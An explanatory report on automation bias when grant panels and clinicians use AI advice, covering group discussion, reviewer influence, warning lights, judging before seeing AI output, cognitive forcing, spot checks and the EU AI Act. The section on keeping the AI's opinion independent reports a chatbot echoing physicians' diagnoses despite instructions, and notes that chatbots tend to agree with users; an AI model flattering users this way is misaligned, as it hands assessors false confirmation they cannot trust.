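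Only one of the four versions of the devil's advocate, the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was small (about 0.14 standard deviations) and only just significant (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, one such result could be due to chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, which is the error a panel would most want a devil's advocate to prevent.

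The researchers had also trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. The devil's advocate didn't reliably help with these cases, perhaps because it was given the AI's prediction but no information about how the AI had been trained. It objected in the same way whether the prediction was right or wrong, so its objections could at best prompt the group to reconsider, without giving them evidence about whether the prediction was right.

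People who had the version that improved accuracy rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' contributions less useful. The researchers suggest that the constant argument made people uncomfortable. A funder that judged such a tool by whether panel members liked it might therefore drop the only version that helped. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards and sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it, so a newer model might argue better.

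### How reviewers influence one another

Panel members influence one another even without AI. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested this during a real competition for early-stage medical research. Faculty members from seven American medical schools independently scored 47 proposals. The researchers then showed 247 of these reviewers invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. The invented scores were randomly higher or lower than the reviewer's own, except at the ends of the scale. Only the original scores counted towards the awards.

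Reviewers revised their scores 47% of the time. They lowered very good scores in 64% of cases but raised very bad ones in only 24%. Statistically, a reviewer who wants to be accurate should give a colleague's score the same weight whether it is higher or lower than her own.

Jacqueline Lane, who later led the MIT Solve experiment, and her colleagues drew a similar conclusion from two field experiments on grant reviewing. Roberto (2022), in *Negativity Bias*, quotes their view that negative information is more powerful, so sharing scores can make panels more conservative. Both papers may draw on some of the same evidence, as both used reviewers from seven institutions and manipulated other people's scores in the same way.

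Neither paper tested AI scores, but the results suggest that overly harsh AI reviews would do more harm in a panel than overly generous ones. Suppose three reviewers would each have given a proposal 5 out of 6, but one reads an AI review that wrongly calls the methods unsound and gives it a 2. If her colleagues behave like the medical reviewers, they are more likely to come down towards 2 than she is to go up towards 5. If the AI review were too generous instead, her colleagues' lower scores would probably bring hers down. Low scores would be a particular worry if panels, like the MIT Solve screeners, are more inclined to follow an AI's rejections when it gives reasons.

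Some members are also harder to sway than others. Very highly cited reviewers revised their scores 24% less often than the rest, and women revised theirs 13% more often than men, although everyone was anonymous. If an eminent member accepts an error from an AI review, her colleagues may have trouble changing her mind, and those who defer to her may adopt the error without seeing the review. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* notes that researchers have rarely studied how AI agents affect groups in which some members have more power than others.

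### Who sees the output, and when

If every member sees the same AI review, its errors can affect every vote. If only one of three members sees it and the others judge alone, the calculation above gives a majority error rate of 10.4%, the same as without AI, provided that the AI is no worse than that member. A funder could give the AI review to a single reader on each proposal, but her colleagues would have to score the proposal before hearing from her, or her opinion may pass the AI's error on to them.

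The reader should also tell the panel which of her points came from the AI. The panel can reasonably give more weight to an objection that two members raise independently, but not to one that both got from the same AI review. Using different chatbots doesn't avoid the problem, because different AI models often raise the same criticisms, as Kim and colleagues found. If members hide their use of AI, the panel can't discount these repeated objections.

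If only the chair sees the AI output, most members vote without seeing it, but the chair often decides which proposals the panel discusses at length. If she uses AI scores to pick them, a good proposal with a low score may get two minutes of discussion while a weaker one gets ten. The other members couldn't question the scores, and might not know they existed.

When a panel sees the AI's output also matters. In Wang, Li and Zhu (2026), *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative Processes, Collaboration, and Creative Confidence*, six teams of design students ranked their own ideas before an AI scored them, and they rarely changed their final choices. They used the scores mostly to find criteria they had overlooked and to justify their choices. Their ratings of how well they had worked together also fell, from 4.40 to 3.78 out of 5. The study had only 30 students and no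 control group, and people may be more attached to their own ideas than to a stranger's proposal. The medical reviewers also gave a score before seeing the AI's output, but they still revised it nearly half the time.

None of these experiments observed a working funding panel discussing AI output. Boudreau's review *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026) finds that causal research is limited even on ordinary peer review.

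### Who answers for the verdict

A panel usually issues its verdict jointly, so no single member has to explain why she believed the AI. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. They may have relied on the aid because they felt less responsible, or they may have reported feeling less responsible afterwards to explain their reliance.

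Making people formally accountable may not be enough. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed.

 

Telling some of the pilots they would be accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that a funder could make its assessors more careful by making them feel responsible.

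When the pilots described their decisions, they also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had not been there. This could undermine a panel's discussion, which depends on members' accounts of what they read. A member who says "I checked the sample size" may be sincere but mistaken. If she also has to give the page number, a colleague can check that page during the meeting.

In the first recidivism experiment, groups gave the AI a larger share of the credit for correct predictions than individuals did, but they did not blame it more for wrong ones. The participants were lay people who divided responsibility on a pie chart and did not have to explain a decision to an applicant. A panel that rejects a proposal may have to give the applicant its reasons, and nobody on the panel can defend those reasons if they came from an AI review that every member assumed someone else had checked.

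## What else brings reliance in line with how good the AI is?

Besides training assessors, a funder can change the software and the order of work. It can warn assessors when the AI is probably wrong, have them judge a proposal before they see the AI's verdict, make them pause before accepting it, or help them check claims quickly. Warnings raised physicians' scores in one randomised trial, while the order of work made less difference in another. The case for links to sources and spot checks rests more on argument than on experiments.

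### A traffic light on the advice

The group in Lahore that ran the two trials of AI-trained physicians later tested a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

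The trial's registry entry, also called *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the researchers planned to calculate the light:

1. Three language models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. It compares the average with ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests. The light is red if the average is lower, orange if it is at least as high but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

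Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75, so the light is red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 45 average about 82, so the light is orange, because two models' high ratings offset the third's low one.

Under this rule, a less accurate tool also gives fewer red lights for the same ratings, although its users need more warnings. If the tool's accuracy on the tests were only 60%, for example, an average rating of 75 would produce an orange light instead of a red one. A funder could avoid this by checking how often past recommendations with a given rating were right and setting the thresholds accordingly.

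The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. But a reassuring light may also have led physicians to accept more of the sound advice. The researchers have promised to release the data once the paper is published, which should let others separate the two effects. The physicians received the accuracy note and the light together, so the trial can't show which helped.

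The two trials used different models and marked the answers differently, so their results don't show that the signals recovered about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to wrong advice in the earlier trial. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that copies trial registrations, the top diagnosis earned up to 18 points in the newer trial and each plausible diagnosis earned one, whereas the top diagnosis earned at most two points in the earlier trial.

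### When three models share an error

The light may work less well on the errors that AI tools make unprompted. In the trial, the three models rated advice in which the researchers had planted errors. In ordinary use, they would be rating mistakes that a language model had generated as plausible advice. One of the three, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the advice.

Models from different companies can share an error for several reasons. They are given the same proposal, so if the applicants wrongly claim that nobody has tried their method before, all of them may repeat the claim. They are trained on much of the same published text, so they may repeat a belief that the field has since abandoned. They also miss results published after their training, unless they can search for them. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of reviews, AI models repeated one another's criticisms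 far more often than humans did, which suggests that such overlap is common.

Approval from several checking models is weaker evidence when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong 20% of the time, and each of three checking models approves 95% of its sound recommendations and 30% of its flawed ones. If the models err independently, all three approve a flawed recommendation only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and fewer than 1% of the recommendations they approve unanimously are wrong. Now suppose that all three always approve half of the tool's errors because they share the misconception behind them. About 13% of the unanimously approved recommendations are then wrong. That is lower than the tool's overall error rate of 20%, but an assessor who accepts these recommendations without checking them will still be wrong about one time in eight.

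On a panel, the light would suit factual statements best. A funder's staff could check a few hundred statements from old AI summaries and use the share that were right as the baseline. There is no equivalent baseline for "fund" or "do not fund". Three extra models would also add to the running costs, and the funder might have to send confidential proposals to three companies.

### Judging first, or reading the AI first

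An assessor who forms her own view before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate* (2026), tested the effect of this order with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a partner in diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases.

Twenty-seven physicians could use the AI's analysis from the start. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a table that showed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticised each diagnosis. These physicians then kept or revised their answers.

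| How physicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant.

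That result doesn't settle which order a funder should choose. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so following it closely usually worked well. The researchers also planted no errors, so the study doesn't show which order better protects physicians when the AI is wrong. The models that Thelwall and colleagues tested on grant applications were nowhere near good enough to justify the same deference.

The 75% also comes from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted the AI, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

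Experiments suggest that people resist wrong AI advice better when they judge the case themselves first. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 studies of automation bias. In one, by Agudo and colleagues, participants judged a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The review also describes a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which radiologists and cardiologists were more accurate when they saw the AI's advice first, but were also more influenced by it when it was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own view, or became complacent when the AI agreed with them.

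Time also affects how much people rely on AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people who had longer to look at a task before seeing the AI's suggestion trusted their own judgement more, and those who had less time to make the final decision relied more on the AI. Asking panel members for independent scores may therefore help little if they have only three minutes per proposal.

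#### Keeping the AI's opinion independent

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers sometimes influenced the AI's, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the physicians' input. They examined 58 cases. In half, the physician pasted in her answers before the AI gave its own, and in the other half the AI went first. The AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when she went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The analysis was small and unplanned, but it fits other research showing that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

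An assessor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on her draft report may become more confident if it agrees that the methods are weak, although it may have taken that criticism from her draft. A funder can prevent this by generating the AI review from the proposal alone and hiding it until she has submitted her score. The funder shouldn't rely on assessors to follow this procedure on their own. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first didn't always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers.

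### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing builds a pause or a commitment into the software. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds of it with 199 American online workers. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three forcing designs were:

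- the participant had to click a button to see the suggestion
- the participant decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer
- the participant waited 30 seconds for the suggestion

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who were immediately shown its suggestion and reasons followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. With forcing, the share who found the right ingredient despite the AI's error rose from 8% to 27%, but people working without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a delay may work about as well as an independent first decision.

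Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. A quarter of the questions had a wrong suggestion, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. If both changes are real, forcing gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost 5 where it was right:

net effect = (share of cases where the AI is wrong × 19) − (share where it is right × 5)

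With an AI that is right 75% of the time, forcing gives a net gain of about one point. The gain falls to zero when the AI is right about 79% of the time, and at 90% forcing would give a net loss of about 2.6 points. These estimates are rough because the researchers didn't report accuracy on the correct suggestions separately. Still, they suggest that a funder should use forcing only for the parts of a tool's output that are often wrong, such as its verdicts, and not for a reliable budget check.

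#### Who benefited, and who liked it

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing cut the share who followed the AI in choosing the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Only the first group got significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement.

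The researchers worried that forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. The evidence is mixed, because both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other).

The people who enjoyed mental effort also liked forcing less. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, and their desire to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The other group's ratings hardly changed. Academics on a panel probably resemble the first group, so they might benefit from forcing and complain about it. They also have more at stake than online workers choosing ingredients, and may already think hard about a proposal without a 30-second delay. With forty proposals, that delay adds 20 minutes, and assessors could easily spend that time on something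 other than the proposals.

### Making claims quick to check

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, and that getting people to check the AI's output is the most promising remedy. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

Much of the direct evidence on checking comes from a study by Kupfer and colleagues, in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, although careful people might have done so anyway. Telling participants that the AI could make errors led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how much they checked. Participants also checked less when the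 dashboard showed a single matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. The review left out conference papers, where much of the research on human–AI decisions appears, and its search terms missed several relevant studies.

For a panel, the simplest way to encourage checking is to link every sentence of an AI summary to the passage it came from. An assessor who reads that "most patients in a pilot study kept using the app" could click the sentence and see "8 of 11 patients". None of the experiments that Romeo and Conti describe appears to have tested such links. A link can make a claim look better supported than it is, so the software should show the passage itself beside the sentence.

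Links can't reveal what a summary leaves out, because a missing fact has no sentence to link. A fixed list of fields would help. If every summary must state the sample size, the total budget and the ethics approval, with a page number for each, an assessor who sees "not found" in the sample-size field knows to look for the number.

#### Spot checks

An assessor doesn't need to check everything. Suppose a summary makes 20 factual claims and two are wrong. If she checks five at random, she has a 45% chance of finding at least one error. If three assessors each check a different five, the chance that at least one finds an error is 95%. If all three check the same five, perhaps the first five in the summary, the chance stays at 45%. The secretary would therefore have to assign the claims and circulate what each assessor finds.

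At a minute per claim, checking five claims in each of forty proposals would take an assessor more than three hours. Checking only the ten nearest the funding line would take 50 minutes. But early scores decide which proposals are near the line, so an error that put a good proposal well below it would go unchecked.

#### Seeded errors

A funder can measure how well its checks work by adding known mistakes ("seeded errors") to AI summaries and counting how many the assessors report. Suppose they report 12 of 20 seeded errors (60%) and nine errors that the tool made itself. If the tool's own errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones, the tool made about 15 (9 ÷ 0.6), and the assessors missed about six. With only 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the tool could have made anywhere from about 11 to 22 errors.

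A funder should use old proposals, as in the practice exercise described earlier. If it plants errors in a live competition, it should reveal them and let assessors revise their scores before the panel meets, although a false criticism may still leave a bad impression.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override their output. Because the duty is to make good oversight possible, a system could meet it with a clear warning and an override button while its users still accepted most of its errors. Romeo and Conti cite legal research that finds the Act inadequate on automation bias in decisions that people and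 AI make together.

Article 14 probably doesn't apply to most funding panels. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, university admissions and decisions about public benefits, but not the assessment of research proposals. A tool that ranked candidates for a salaried fellowship might count as recruitment, so a funder should ask a lawyer about it. Article 14 is more likely to apply to clinicians reading scans, because AI in medical devices often counts as high-risk.

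As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems of any kind to take measures towards a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who use the systems on their behalf. This would seem to include outside panel members using a funder's tool. The European Commission later proposed replacing this duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so a funder should check the current wording before treating training as a legal requirement.

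The Act normally doesn't apply to a British funder running a British competition, although it can apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI's output.

### What a panel secretary could do now

A secretary who can't commission new software can still change the forms and the order of work. The table lists possible steps, starting with the best supported.

| Step | Main cost | Evidence |
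|---|---|---|
| Collect each assessor's score before showing AI output | Assessors must read the proposal first, so the AI saves less time | Moderate: several experiments found that judging first reduces the influence of wrong advice, though Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage in accuracy |
| Show a warning light on factual claims | Building and testing it | Limited: one randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors |
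| Generate the AI review without the assessor's draft | Almost none | Limited: one analysis of 58 medical cases |
| Give a page number for every claim in a summary | Some work by the supplier | Weak: a sound argument and indirect evidence about checking |
| Divide spot checks among assessors | About five minutes per proposal for each assessor | Weak: the arithmetic is sound, but depends on assessors recognising the errors |
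| Seed errors in a practice round | Staff time to prepare the material | Strong as a way to measure reliance, untested as a way to improve it on panels |

None of this evidence comes from a working funding panel. Collecting assessors' scores before they see the AI's is still the best place to start, because the secretary can then see which scores moved towards the AI's and ask those assessors what persuaded them.

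The secretary can also ask the supplier to hide the overall verdict until the assessor has read the individual criticisms, and to leave the comment box empty where the tool has nothing definite to report. The Research on Research Institute's handbook, *Funding by Algorithm*, offers practical guidance on wider questions, such as whether to use AI at all. The institute developed it with 13 funding organisations, some only starting to explore AI and others already using it.
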